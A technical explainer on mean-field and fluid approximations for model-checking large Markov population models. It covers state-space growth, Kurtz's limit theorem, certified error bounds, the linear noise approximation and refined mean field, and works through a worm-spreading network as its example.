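# Mean-field and fluid approximations for verifying very large agent populations

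## Population models and the growth of their state spaces

Mean-field (or fluid) approximation is a mathematical technique for analysing systems in which many similar agents interact, such as computers on a network, molecules in a cell or people in an epidemic. It tracks the fraction of agents in each condition instead of each individual agent, and replaces the random changes in those fractions with a differential equation. Computer scientists have adopted it for formal verification, which checks mathematically whether a system meets a stated requirement. The usual verification algorithms examine every state that a system can reach, but a population of a few hundred agents can have more states than any computer could store.

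### Markov chains and transition rates

The standard model of such a population is a Markov chain, a random process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. In continuous time, a move can happen at any moment, and each possible move has a transition rate. A move with rate λ happens within a very short time dt with probability of about λ·dt. In the absence of other moves, the wait for it has an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ, so a machine that fails at a rate of 0.1 per day lasts ten days on average.

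Usually several moves are possible at once, and whichever happens first determines the next state. In his lecture slides, Katoen gives the probability that a move happens first as its rate divided by the sum of the rates of all the possible moves. The rates are therefore enough to simulate the chain by repeatedly drawing a waiting time and a move, then updating the state. They are also enough to write equations for the probability of every state over time, but this requires one equation per state, which becomes a problem for large populations.

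### A worm in a network

Bortolussi, Lanciani and Nenzi (2017), in *Model Checking Markov Population Models by Stochastic Approximations*, illustrate their definitions with a worm that spreads through a peer-to-peer network of N computers. Each computer is susceptible (S), infected (I) or patched (R), and a patched computer is temporarily immune. They define an agent class as a finite set of states together with the labelled moves an agent can make between them. In this example, the agent class describes a single computer with its three states.

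A population model consists of N agents of that class, a starting state and a list of global transitions. Each global transition specifies which agents change state together and has a rate function that gives the speed of the event from the numbers of agents in each state. X_S, X_I and X_R are the numbers of susceptible, infected and patched computers. The worm model has five global transitions, shown here with the constants that Bortolussi and colleagues use in their experiments.

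| Event | Change | Rate in the whole network | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection from outside, for example by e-mail | S → I | κ_ext · X_S | 0.1 |
| Infection by another computer in the network | S → I, while the sender stays in I | κ_inf · X_S · X_I / N | 1 |
| Patching of an infected computer | I → R | κ_patch1 · X_I | 0.08 |
| Patching of a susceptible computer | S → R | κ_patch0 · X_S | 0.001 |
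| Loss of immunity, for example to a new version of the worm | R → S | κ_loss · X_R | 0.01 |

Four of the rates are a constant per computer multiplied by the number of computers to which the event can happen. Infection inside the network involves two computers. Each infected computer sends the worm at rate κ_inf to a computer picked at random, and the worm infects the target only if it is susceptible, which has probability X_S/N. Multiplying by the number of infected computers gives the formula in the table. Each susceptible computer is therefore infected from inside the network at rate κ_inf · X_I / N, which depends on the fraction of infected computers and not on the size of the network.

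Suppose the network has 1,000 computers, of which 600 are susceptible, 300 infected and 100 patched. Infections from inside the network then occur at rate 600 × 300 / 1,000 = 180, and infections from outside at rate 60. Infected machines are patched at rate 24, patched machines lose immunity at rate 1, and susceptible machines are patched at rate 0.6. These rates sum to 265.6, so the next event comes after about 0.004 time units on average, and there is a 68% probability that it is an infection from inside the network. After such an infection, the counts are 599, 301 and 100, and the rates change slightly.

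Dividing the counts by N gives the occupancy vector, which lists the fraction of agents in each state. In this example it is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and it has three entries however many computers the network has.

Counting agents by state assumes that agents in the same state are interchangeable, which is often untrue in real networks. The worm above picks its targets from the whole network, so it makes no difference which 300 computers are infected. If it could travel only along certain links, ten infected computers in a tight cluster would mostly message one another, while ten scattered ones would reach many more victims. Counting the infected computers would not distinguish these cases. *Reducing Spreading Processes on Networks to Markov Population Models* (Großmann and Bortolussi, 2019) handles such contact networks by dividing the computers into groups and counting how many are in each state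 within each group. It derives transition rates by treating all arrangements with the same counts as equally likely, which is in general an approximation. The assumption of a constant N, by contrast, is mainly a convenience, and Bortolussi and colleagues note that one can drop it with some extra care.

### Counting the states

Each computer can be in any of three states, so a model that tracks all N computers individually has 3^N states. For 1,000 computers, this number has 478 digits. Großmann and Bortolussi give the general rule that the total number of states is the number of states per agent raised to the power of the number of agents.

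When agents are interchangeable, a verifier can record only how many are in each state without losing any information about the population. This reduces the worm model to (N+1)(N+2)/2 states, or 501,501 for 1,000 computers, which is small by current standards. With k states per agent, the number of population states is the binomial coefficient C(N+k−1, k−1). For a fixed k, this grows polynomially in N, with degree k−1, so each state that a modeller adds to the agent raises the degree by one.

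| N | Three states, named agents | Three states, counted | Ten states, counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59,049 | 66 | 92,378 |
| 100 | 5 × 10^47 | 5,151 | 4 × 10^12 |
| 1,000 | 1 × 10^477 | 501,501 | 3 × 10^21 |
| 1,000,000 | about 10^477,121 | 5 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^48 |

Even a simple program can have ten states, for example if it can be idle, waiting, working, retrying or failed and also carries one yes-or-no flag. The state space also grows quickly when a population has more than one class of agent. In *Fluid Model Checking*, Bortolussi and Hillston (2012) study clients that send requests to servers, with four states for each client and four for each server. With 100 clients and 50 servers, one of the sizes they test, the counts of agents in each state can take about four billion combinations of values.

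Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024), in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, compared programs that build the complete list of states, on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. The conventional programs need memory in proportion to the number of states. Storing just one eight-byte probability for each of 3 × 10^21 states would take about 180 billion such machines. Even the three-state worm model would need more memory than one such machine has well before the network reaches a million computers.

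The number of states can overstate the difficulty of analysing a model, because regular models compress well. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) cites an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol that handled models with more than 10^10 states using decision diagrams, which store repeated patterns only once. Other methods discard states of negligible probability or merge states with similar counts. These techniques raise the limit on model size, sometimes greatly, but 3 × 10^21 is still about three hundred billion times the Bluetooth figure, so counting alone is not enough for large populations of even moderately complicated agents.

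### Model checking and how to read its formulas

Model checking automatically tests whether a model meets a requirement. It takes two inputs: a description of the system, from which a program can generate the states, and a property written in a formal logic (Hillston, 2016, *Model checking single agent behaviours by fluid approximation*). When the model is a Markov chain, the requirement is usually that some probability lies above or below a threshold. A model checker returns yes or no, and can also report the probability.

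A short description typically generates a much larger model. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the model checker Storm, models a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. With two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and a raven two steps away, the model has 90 states. The full game uses the same few pages of code with larger starting numbers and has about 22,500 states.

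For chains in continuous time the standard language is Continuous Stochastic Logic (CSL), which dates from the 1990s. One example comes from PRISM's *Property specification*, a page in the manual of a widely used model checker:

`P<0.1 [ F<=100 num_errors > 5 ]`

P stands for probability and F for "at some point in the future". In plain words, the probability that more than five errors occur within the first 100 time units is less than 0.1. Hillston's example, in slightly shortened notation, describes an agent that changes colour:

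`P<0.2 [ blue U<1.7 red ]`

U stands for "until". The formula is true if the agent has a probability below 0.2 of turning red within 1.7 time units and staying blue until then. An agent that goes from blue to green to red does not count, even if it turns red within 1.7 time units.

Blue now stands for "susceptible" and red for "infected", and the network is the smallest possible, a single computer. Bortolussi and Hillston describe the standard way to check such a formula, which is to delete all moves out of the goal state and out of states that break the condition, because success and failure are both final. The probability of success by time 1.7 is then the probability that the chain is in the goal state at time 1.7.

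A result checked on a small network may not hold for a larger one. With one computer, infection from outside (rate 0.1) and patching (rate 0.001) are the only ways to leave the susceptible state. The probability of infection by time 1.7 is (0.1/0.101) × (1 − e^(−0.101 × 1.7)), or about 0.16, so the formula is true. In a network of 1,000 computers, all susceptible at the start, each computer can also be infected by the others. Its probability of infection by time 1.7 rises to about 0.32, as estimated from the limiting differential equation, so the formula is false.

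### What a verifier may ask about a population

The formula about the susceptible computer concerns a single agent. Bortolussi and Hillston argue that such questions matter because a network user cares about their own waiting time or risk of a time-out, and an ecologist may want to know one animal's chances of survival. They also point out that a single agent stays random even when the population around it behaves almost predictably. The infected fraction of a large network may follow a nearly smooth curve, but which computers will be infected next can't be predicted from that curve.

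Other questions concern the fraction of agents in some condition. Kwiatkowska and colleagues ask, for example, how likely it is that more than 10% of a population is infected within two weeks. Bortolussi and colleagues allow the condition to be an agent's whole history. One of their requirements for the worm is that, with probability at least 0.8, at most a third of the computers are infected twice from inside the network within four time units, the first infection occurring between times 1 and 2. A model checker must track each computer's progress through that history, which adds states to the agent and makes the counting problem worse.

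If all computers start in the same state, the probability that a given computer becomes infected equals the average fraction that do, but it does not determine how much that fraction varies. A 10% risk for each computer could mean that about a tenth of the network is infected every time, or that the whole network is infected one time in ten.

A distribution-level guarantee concerns the fraction of agents in a given condition, or the probability that a typical agent reaches that condition. Such a guarantee allows exceptions. For example, under a guarantee that at most 1% of a million computers are infected, up to 10,000 may still be infected.

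Some requirements allow no exceptions and must hold for every agent in populations of every size. One agent's violation, in a population of any size, refutes such a requirement. An exact parameterized proof shows that a property holds for every population size.

One property of this kind is easy to prove for the worm model, namely that a patched computer never becomes infected without first becoming susceptible again. For any N and any rates, a computer can leave the patched state only by losing immunity, which makes it susceptible. The proof is short because it uses only the moves of one computer. When a property depends on how agents interact, a proof has to cover infinitely many networks at once, and for unrestricted systems the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it in every case.

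## The differential-equation limit of a growing population

Every random event in the worm model makes the occupancy fractions jump, but the jumps get smaller as the network grows, so in a large network their path over time looks almost smooth. Scientists had long used ordinary differential equations for random processes of this kind, such as radioactive decay and population growth. Kurtz (1970), in *Solutions of ordinary differential equations as limits of pure jump Markov processes*, gave conditions under which the random path approaches the solution of such an equation, called the fluid limit, as N grows without bound. Computing the fluid limit takes one equation per agent state, so the worm model needs three for a network of any size.

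### From random jumps to a drift

The simplest example in *Differential equation approximations for Markov chains* (Darling and Norris, 2008) is a counter that goes up by one at random moments, at rate λN. Dividing the counter by N reduces each step to 1/N, so the scaled counter rises by λ per unit of time on average. When N is large, the randomness in the many small steps largely averages out, and the scaled counter stays close to the line λt. This is the law of large numbers, which also explains why the share of heads in a long series of coin tosses is close to a half.

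The worm network works the same way. The earlier example with 1,000 computers has 265.6 events per time unit, and each moves two of the fractions by a thousandth. A network of a million computers with the same fractions has 265,600 events per time unit, and each moves two fractions by a millionth. The fractions therefore change at the same average speed in both networks.

This average speed is called the drift. It is the sum, over all kinds of event, of the change each event makes to the occupancy vector multiplied by the rate of that event. In the example, infections raise the infected fraction by 0.24 per time unit and patching lowers it by 0.024, so its drift is 0.216. The drift is −0.2396 for the susceptible fraction and 0.0236 for the patched fraction.

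### The worm's three equations

The fluid limit is the path that always moves at exactly the speed of the drift. With s, i and r for the susceptible, infected and patched fractions, and with the constants from the earlier table, the equations are:

ds/dt = −0.1·s − s·i − 0.001·s + 0.01·r

di/dt = 0.1·s + s·i − 0.08·i

dr/dt = 0.08·i + 0.001·s − 0.01·r

Each term comes from one row of that table. It has a minus sign in the equation for the state that computers leave and a plus sign in the equation for the state they enter, so the three right-hand sides add to zero and the fractions always add to 1.

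The product s·i makes the equations nonlinear, and the practical way to solve them is numerically. Bortolussi and colleagues start with every computer in the network susceptible. From this initial state, a standard fourth-order Runge–Kutta method gives the following path.

| Time | Susceptible | Infected | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 84.7% | 14.7% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 59.1% | 38.2% | 2.7% |
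| 4 | 14.9% | 73.0% | 12.1% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 56.2% | 43.1% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 28.8% | 69.7% |
| 50 | 3.8% | 11.3% | 84.9% |
| Resting point | 4.1% | 10.6% | 85.3% |

Infections from outside start the outbreak. Once more than a tenth of the network is infected, which happens before time 1, most new infections come from inside. The infected fraction peaks at about 75.6% near time 4.9, when few susceptible computers remain. Patching then outpaces new infections. Because immunity lasts 100 time units on average, most computers end up patched. The last row shows the point where all three drifts are zero.

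### Kurtz's theorem

For population models, the theorem needs three conditions:

- **Density-dependent rates.** The total rate of each kind of event is N times a function of the occupancy vector, either exactly or in the limit of large N, and each event changes the state of a fixed number of agents.
- **Lipschitz drift.** There is a constant L such that the drifts at any two occupancy vectors differ by at most L times the distance between the vectors.
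- **Converging start.** The starting occupancy vector approaches a fixed vector x(0) as N grows.

Let Y(t) be the random occupancy vector in a population of size N, and let x(t) be the solution of the differential equation that starts at x(0). The conclusion, as Bortolussi and Hillston state it, is that for every finite time horizon T and every tolerance ε > 0,

P( the largest distance between Y(t) and x(t) for 0 ≤ t ≤ T exceeds ε ) → 0 as N → ∞.

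The theorem holds for a fixed horizon and tolerance as the network size N grows. Suppose a verifier chooses a horizon of 10 time units, a tolerance of 0.01 and an acceptable risk of one in a thousand. Above some network size, the risk of straying from the curve by more than 0.01 before time 10 is less than one in a thousand. A longer horizon or a tighter tolerance may require a larger network. The theorem does not give the required size, and finding it requires an explicit error bound.

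The guarantee covers the whole path up to time T at once. This is stronger than guaranteeing that the path is probably close to the curve at each separate moment, which would still allow almost every run to stray at some moment. However, the tolerance applies to fractions, so in a network of a million computers, a tolerance of 0.01 allows an error of 10,000 computers. For any particular N, the probability of a larger error can still be positive.

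### What goes wrong without each condition

If the rate of infection inside the network were κ_inf · X_S · X_I, without the division by N, each infected computer would send more messages in a larger network. The drift would grow in proportion to N, and in the limit the outbreak would take no time. Bortolussi and Hillston point out that modellers can usually avoid this by scaling the constants with N. The rates do not have to fit the formula exactly for every N. For example, in *A Class Of Mean Field Interaction Models for Computer and Communication Systems*, Benaïm and Le Boudec (2008) analyse malware that becomes active when two dormant computers meet. A computer cannot meet itself, so if a fraction D of the network is dormant, the chance of a meeting is proportional to D − 1/N, and the 1/N term disappears in the limit.

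Large jumps can break the approximation even when the drift looks normal. Suppose a network operator issues updates at rate 0.01, and each update patches every infected computer at once. On average, this lowers the infected fraction i by 0.01·i per time unit, so the drift is the same as if each owner patched their own computer at rate 0.01. But with the operator's updates, the infected fraction drops to zero in a single jump at a random time, however large the network is. *Convergence of Feller Processes*, a set of lecture notes that restates Kurtz's theorem in a general form, excludes such cases by also requiring that jumps above a certain length contribute nothing to the drift in the limit, and that this length shrink to zero.

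A similar problem arises when part of the system does not grow with N, such as a single gateway that is either working or broken. Franz, Liebscher and Zeiser (2012), in *Piecewise-Deterministic Markov Processes as Limits of Markov Jump Processes*, prove a limit theorem for systems whose parts scale differently, and their limit is still partly random. In the gateway example, the population would follow one differential equation while the gateway works and another while it is broken, with random switches between them. A shared component is less of a problem if it changes much faster than the population. Benaïm and Le Boudec allow a shared resource, such as a radio channel, to change state at every time step while each agent rarely changes, and the limit in their model is deterministic.

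The Lipschitz condition ensures that the differential equation has exactly one solution from each starting point. Without it, there may be no single curve to converge to. For example, the equation dx/dt = √x with x(0) = 0 has the solutions x(t) = 0, x(t) = t²/4, and infinitely many others that stay at zero for a while before rising. The worm's drift meets the condition because it contains only sums and products of fractions between 0 and 1. Bortolussi and Hillston describe a common modelling choice that violates it, in which servers work at full speed as long as at least one job is waiting, so the drift changes abruptly when the queue empties.

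Other drifts are Lipschitz in the region that matters but not everywhere. Darling (2002), in *Fluid Limits of Pure Jump Markov Processes*, recommends choosing a region around the solution where the condition holds and applying the theorem until the random path leaves it. He also proves that, under his conditions, the random path's exit time from the region converges to the solution's exit time.

The condition on the starting point excludes, for example, a network in which a coin toss decides whether half of the computers or none of them start out infected. The two outcomes lead to different curves, and a larger N does not remove the effect of the toss.

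The starting numbers also have to be large for the limit to be informative. Darling and Norris illustrate this with a gunfight between two gangs, in which each surviving gunman hits a random opponent at a fixed rate. If both gangs shoot equally well, the differential equation keeps the difference between the squares of their sizes constant. Under the equation, a gang of 500 therefore beats a gang of 400 with 300 survivors, and a gang of five beats a gang of four with three survivors. But in the random model, the gang of four beats the gang of five 28% of the time.

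### Why the random path stays near the curve

The proof compares two equations. Over any period, the change in the random occupancy vector is the accumulated drift plus whatever the drift does not explain:

Y(t) = Y(0) + ∫₀ᵗ F(Y(u)) du + M(t)

x(t) = x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ F(x(u)) du

F is the drift, and M(t) is the accumulated noise. M is a martingale, meaning its expected future change is zero whatever has happened so far. If infections come faster than their expected rate for a while, M rises, but its expected change from then on is still zero.

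The next step is to show that M is small. The variance of the noise grows at a speed equal to the squared jump length times the event rate, summed over all kinds of event. Squared jump lengths are of order 1/N² and event rates are of order N, so this speed is of order 1/N. In the example with 60% susceptible, 30% infected and 10% patched computers, it is about 0.0005 per time unit for 1,000 computers and 0.0000005 for a million.

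M could still make a brief large excursion. Darling and Norris bound the probability of this with Doob's inequality, which limits how large a martingale is likely to get over a whole period. If the variance grows at a rate of at most A, the probability that M exceeds δ at some time before T is at most 4AT/δ². Since A is of order 1/N, this probability goes to zero as N grows, for any fixed δ.

Small noise alone does not guarantee a small error, because errors can feed on themselves. If the random network has slightly more infected computers than the curve, it also produces infections slightly faster, which widens the gap. The Lipschitz condition limits this effect. Let D(t) be the largest distance between the two paths up to time t, and m the largest size of M up to time T. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

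D(t) ≤ |Y(0) − x(0)| + m + L · ∫₀ᵗ D(u) du.

A gap that satisfies this inequality grows no faster than a debt with continuously compounded interest at rate L. This is Gronwall's lemma, and it gives

D(T) ≤ ( |Y(0) − x(0)| + m ) · e^(LT).

For fixed T, the exponential factor is constant, and the starting error and the noise both shrink to zero as N grows. The right-hand side therefore goes to zero, which proves the theorem. If the rates fit the limiting formula only approximately, the proof needs one more small term for the mismatch.

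The exponential factor is also why the horizon must be finite. If L is 1, the factor is about 55 for a horizon of 4 time units and about 22,000 for a horizon of 10, so this argument gives no useful bound over the long run.

### Agents that move in step

In some systems, all agents update at the same moments, for example at the ticks of a shared clock. Le Boudec, McDonald and Mundinger (2007), in *A Generic Mean Field Convergence Result for Systems of Interacting Objects*, prove a limit theorem for this case. At each step, every agent moves from its current state to a new one with probabilities that may depend on the occupancy vector. A matrix K(m) lists these probabilities when the occupancy vector is m. The limit is a recurrence, a rule that calculates each occupancy vector from the previous one:

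μ(t+1) = μ(t) · K(μ(t))

The theorem requires K to be continuous and the starting vector to converge with probability 1 to a fixed vector μ(0). K may also vary with N if it converges uniformly to a continuous limit. Under these conditions, the occupancy vector at any fixed time t converges to μ(t) with probability 1. The theorem needs no Lipschitz condition, because a recurrence always has exactly one next value. It does not cover behavior as time goes to infinity.

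They also allow the probabilities to depend on a summary of the population's past, such as the length of a shared queue. In their main application, honest peers rate a subject on a scale with 257 levels, and liars always report the lowest rating. Peers ignore reports that are too far from their own opinion. The subject's true rating is about 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. When 30% of observations come from liars, some ratings gather around the true value and others around a value close to zero, and the split depends on the initial opinions. When only 1% come from liars, the ratings gather around the true value alone. In the 30% case, a simulation with 100 honest peers agreed with the recurrence, which tracks 257 fractions instead of about 10^241 combinations of ratings.

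The timing of agents' choices can determine whether a population settles or keeps oscillating. Suppose each program in a large population uses one of two servers, A or B, and chooses A with a probability equal to the fraction currently using B. If all the programs choose at the same moment and 80% start on A, then 20% are on A after one step, 80% after two, and the share keeps alternating. If instead each program chooses at its own random times, at rate 1, the fraction a on server A follows da/dt = 1 − 2a and settles at one half.

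Benaïm and Le Boudec show that a discrete-time model can converge to either a recurrence or a differential equation, depending on the expected number of changes per agent per step. If this number stays roughly constant as N grows, the limit is a recurrence. If it goes to zero, as it does when only one randomly chosen agent acts at each step, the limit is a differential equation in rescaled time, where N steps count as one unit.

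### Mean values, diffusions and games

The fluid limit equals the average behaviour of a finite population when all rates are linear, but the two can differ when they are not. In a linear example from Darling and Norris, customers arrive at a queue at rate N and each leaves at rate 1. The average of the queue's scaled length follows dx/dt = 1 − x exactly, for every N. The worm's infection rate is nonlinear because it contains the product s·i. The exact equation for the average infected fraction therefore contains the average of s·i, while the fluid limit uses the average of s multiplied by the average of i. These differ by the covariance of s and i, which measures how the two fractions vary together.

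The gap is largest in a network with a single computer. That computer is never susceptible and infected at the same time, so s·i is always zero. This is why the computer in the earlier example had only about half the infection risk that the differential equation gives. The gap shrinks quickly as the population grows. For agents that all update at the same time, Gast, Latella and Massink (2018), in *A Refined Mean Field Approximation of Synchronous Discrete-Time Population Models*, prove that it is of order 1/N when the transition probabilities are smooth enough.

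A diffusion limit, by contrast, stays random however large N becomes. Darling and Norris explain that in a diffusion limit, jumps average zero, have a size of order 1/√N, and occur at a rate of order N. The squared jump length multiplied by the rate is then of order 1, so the noise does not shrink. The linear noise approximation uses the same scaling to describe a population's small fluctuations around its fluid limit.

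The phrase "mean-field limit" can also refer to a model in which the typical agent remains random. *Well-Posedness and Propagation of Chaos for Multi-Agent Models with Strategies* (Baldi and Morandotti, 2025) studies agents that move through space, each subject to its own random disturbances. As the number of agents grows, the distribution of the whole population becomes deterministic, but each agent still follows a random path that depends on this distribution. The agents' strategies also change over time, but by a fixed rule.

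In mean-field games, agents optimise instead of following a fixed rule. In a game version of the worm model, each owner would choose how often to patch by weighing the effort of patching against the risk of infection. That risk depends on the future infected fraction, which depends on what all the other owners choose. A solution is a population path to which every owner's choice is a best response, and which those choices together produce. Finding one usually means solving one equation forwards in time for the population and another backwards in time for the best choice. There may be several solutions, whereas a Lipschitz differential equation has only one from a given start.

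## Error bounds for finite populations

Kurtz's theorem guarantees that a large enough network stays close to its fluid limit, but a verifier usually has a network of a particular size and needs to know how large the error could be. There are three errors to consider, which can be illustrated by simulating the worm many times in a network of 1,000 computers. The path deviation of a run is its largest distance from the fluid limit's curve. At any fixed time, the runs scatter around their average, and the width of this scatter measures the random fluctuations. The average also differs slightly from the curve, and this difference is the bias. As the population size N grows, path deviations and fluctuations typically shrink in proportion to 1/√N and bias in proportion to 1/N, so in a large population the bias is usually much smaller than the other two errors.

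A certified bound gives a specific number for a given N, such as a failure probability of at most 1%. A rate such as O(1/N) means only that the error is at most some constant divided by N. If nobody knows the constant, the rate can't show that 1,000 computers are enough.

### A certified bound on the path

Darling and Norris calculate an explicit bound for a simple epidemic. Infected individuals recover at rate 1 and then stay immune, so one time unit is the average length of an infection. Each susceptible individual becomes infected at rate λ times the infected fraction. For a horizon t and a tolerance ε no larger than t, the probability that the susceptible or infected fraction strays from the fluid limit by more than ε before time t is at most

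The error bound is 4 · exp(−N ε² / C), where C = 18 (λ + 1) t · e^(2Kt + 1) and K = λ + max(λ, 1).

K is a Lipschitz constant of the drift. Every quantity in the formula is known, so the bound is certified. Its proof follows the same steps as that of Kurtz's theorem above, but uses an exponential inequality for martingales in place of Doob's inequality, so the bound on the failure probability falls exponentially with N instead of in proportion to 1/N.

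For 99% confidence, the bound must be at most 0.01, which requires N ≥ C · ln(400) / ε². With λ = 2 and a tolerance of 0.05, K is 4 and the required populations are as follows.

| Horizon t | Agents required | Part of this due to the factor e^(2Kt) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.6 million | 55 |
| 1 | 1.05 billion | 2,981 |
| 2 | 6.25 trillion | 8.9 million |
| 10 | 2 × 10^41 | 5.5 × 10^34 |

Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.99% increases the required population by a factor of only 1.8, while halving the tolerance quadruples it. The horizon matters most, because each extra time unit multiplies the required population by at least about 3,000. For a horizon as long as two average infections, the required population is already several hundred times the number of people on Earth.

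### Why the bound is so loose

The factor e^(2Kt) comes from Gronwall's lemma, which Darling and Norris call "a blunt instrument". The lemma assumes the worst case, in which every disturbance grows at rate K for the whole period. A Lipschitz constant has no sign, so the lemma treats a drift that pulls the population back towards the curve as if it pushed the population away.

The queue from the previous section shows how much this can matter. Its fluid limit follows dx/dt = 1 − x, so a queue that is too long shrinks and one that is too short grows. Let D(t) be the gap between the random queue and the curve, and M(t) the accumulated noise. If the gap starts at zero, then

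D(t) = M(t) − ∫₀ᵗ e^(−(t−u)) M(u) du.

If the noise never exceeds m, the gap never exceeds 2m over any time horizon. Gronwall's lemma, by contrast, gives a bound of about 22,000·m at time 10.

The epidemic bound is also loose because the general proof divides the tolerance equally among an error in the starting point, a mismatch in the drift, and noise. Only the noise is present in the epidemic, so a proof written for this case would need one ninth as many agents. This reduction is small compared with the exponential factor.

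Better bounds over long periods require studying how the differential equation responds to small disturbances. Darling and Norris suggest differentiating its solution with respect to the starting point, which sometimes shows that disturbances decay. To bound the final size of the epidemic, they instead divide every rate by the number of infected individuals, which changes the timing of events but not the probabilities of which event happens next. The final size therefore has the same distribution, but the fluid limit of the altered epidemic ends at a finite time. This gives a bound of the same form, 4 · exp(−N ε² / C), where C depends only on λ and the initial infected fraction. They do not calculate this C. With λ = 2 and 10% infected at the start, the limiting final size is about 83% of the population.

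Stability can also let more general results hold without a fixed time horizon. *Uniform-in-Time Convergence Rates to a Nonlinear Markov Chain* (2025) proves convergence rates that hold for all times at once, provided that disturbances to the limiting equation decay exponentially. It applies them to large games in which players care about their long-run average costs. A verifier would still have to find the constants in these rates for a particular model. The stability condition also excludes populations with several equilibria.

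### The size of random fluctuations

The linear noise approximation estimates how widely the runs scatter. It magnifies the gap between the random occupancy vector Y(t) and the fluid limit x(t) by √N. As Bortolussi and colleagues explain, the magnified gap √N·(Y(t) − x(t)) converges to a Gaussian process as N grows. If the gap starts at zero, the mean of this process stays at zero, and its covariance matrix C(t) follows the equation

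dC/dt = J·C + C·Jᵀ + G, with C(0) = 0.

J is the Jacobian of the drift, the matrix that describes how each component of the drift responds to a small change in each fraction. Its entries have signs, so it distinguishes disturbances that grow from those that shrink. G describes the new noise and is a sum over the kinds of event. Each term is the event's vector of changes in the counts times its own transpose, multiplied by the event's rate per agent. J and G are evaluated along the fluid limit. The estimated covariance of the occupancy vector is C(t)/N.

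For the queue, J is −1. Near the queue's resting point x = 1, arrivals and departures each contribute 1 to G, so the equation becomes dC/dt = −2C + 2 and C settles at 1. The approximation therefore gives the scaled queue length a variance of 1/N, which matches the exact value.

The same equation shows how loose the epidemic bound is. With λ = 2 and 10% infected at the start, solving it numerically up to time 1 gives a variance of about 0.67/N for the susceptible fraction and 0.45/N for the infected fraction. If the fluctuations are Gaussian, about 1,800 agents are enough to keep the susceptible fraction within 0.05 of the curve at time 1 with 99% probability. Covering the whole path and both fractions would take somewhat more agents, but far fewer than the billion that the certified bound requires.

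In the worm network, C for the infected fraction is about 0.112 at the resting point. A network of 1,000 computers therefore has about 106 infected, with a standard deviation of about 11, and a network of a million has about 106,000 infected, with a standard deviation of about 335.

These estimates are not certified, because the theorem behind them proves that the distribution converges but does not bound how far a network of 1,000 computers is from the Gaussian limit. Bortolussi and colleagues recommend the method for populations in the hundreds, where fluctuations are too large to ignore. Rare events need particular care, because a Gaussian curve that fits well near the centre can still give a poor estimate of a one-in-a-million probability.

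Convergence can also be very slow for a requirement that the fluid limit only just meets. Suppose the infected fraction must never exceed a threshold, and the fluid limit rises exactly to that threshold before falling again. The random path will then cross the threshold in only some runs. Szczegot (2018) studies this situation for a class of discrete-time models in *Sharp approximation for density dependent Markov chains*. The crossing probability approaches a value between 0 and 1, and the first correction for a finite population is of order N^(−1/6). For a million agents, N^(−1/6) is still 0.1.

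### The bias of the average

The average differs from the fluid limit when the drift is nonlinear. The refined mean field method estimates this difference and adds it to the fluid limit as a correction of order 1/N. Gast and Van Houdt introduced the method for continuous-time models in 2017, and Gast and colleagues extended it in 2018 to agents that all update at once.

In the synchronous case, the fluid limit is the recurrence μ(t+1) = μ(t)·K(μ(t)). The correction needs a vector V for the bias and a matrix W for the covariance. Both start at zero and follow

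W(t+1) = Γ(t) + A(t)·W(t)·A(t)ᵀ

V(t+1) = A(t)·V(t) + ½·B(t)·W(t).

A and B contain the first and second derivatives of the recurrence at μ(t), and Γ is N times the covariance of the noise from a single step. The first line carries old fluctuations through the recurrence and adds new noise. The second carries the old bias through the recurrence and adds the new bias that the curvature B creates from fluctuations. If the recurrence is linear, B is zero and there is no bias.

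When the recurrence has continuous second derivatives and the population starts on the fluid limit, the theorem states that

average of Y(t) = μ(t) + V(t)/N + o(1/N)

covariance of Y(t) = W(t)/N + o(1/N),

where o(1/N) stands for a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/N. The theorem gives no bound on the remainder for a particular N, so refined mean field is a better estimate but not a certified one.

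In one example from Gast and colleagues, which is small enough to work through by hand, each agent is in state 0 or state 1. At every step, an agent in state 1 moves to state 0, and an agent in state 0 moves to state 1 with probability αx, where x is the fraction of agents in state 0. The fluid limit is x(t+1) = 1 − α·x(t)². With α = 0.6, it settles at 0.703, where A = −0.844, B = −1.2 and Γ = 0.172. W settles at 0.596 and V at −0.194. For ten agents, the refined estimate of the long-run average is 0.703 + V/10 = 0.684. Gast and colleagues compared such estimates with exact calculations for 10 and 30 agents and found them very accurate at all times.

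With α = 0.75, the fluid limit still settles at a single point, but A is −1 there. Old fluctuations no longer fade, so W keeps growing by about 1/6 per step. The refined estimate becomes unreliable after about 7 steps for 10 agents and 12 steps for 30 agents. The long-run bias is approximately −0.0975/√N, which shrinks much more slowly than 1/N. The theorem guarantees the 1/N rate in the long run only under exponential stability, meaning that disturbances near the resting point die out exponentially.

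In the worm network, the continuous-time version of the correction gives a small bias. At the resting point, the average number of susceptible computers is about 0.1 higher than the fluid limit predicts, and the average number of infected computers is about 0.01 lower. These differences are the same for any large N, because the correction to the fractions is proportional to 1/N. In a network of 1,000 computers, the error in the average number of infected computers is about a thousandth of the standard deviation.

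### How accurate refined mean field has been

The correction is more useful in small populations. Gast and colleagues tested it on a four-state model of a computer epidemic, in which newly infected machines pass through a dormant stage. In simulations with ten computers, the long-run susceptible share was 19.1%. The fluid limit predicted 16.4%, and the refined estimate was 18.9%. Over the whole run, the fluid limit's error sometimes exceeded 0.05, while the refined estimate's error stayed below 0.01.

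They also modelled ten wireless sensors that send data through five gateways. The simulated response time was almost 50% longer than the fluid limit predicted, and the refined estimate was much closer to the simulation. Because the response time is a ratio of fractions, they had to apply the correction to the ratio itself. Correcting each fraction first and then dividing gave a much worse result, because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages.

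*Refined Mean Field Analysis of the Gossip Shuffle Protocol* (Gast, Latella and Massink, 2020) applies the method to a protocol that spreads data through a network. Each node stores a limited number of items and regularly swaps some of them with a random partner. In a network of 2,500 nodes, the fluid limit predicted that every node would have seen a new item just before time 1,000, but in simulations this took until close to 1,500.

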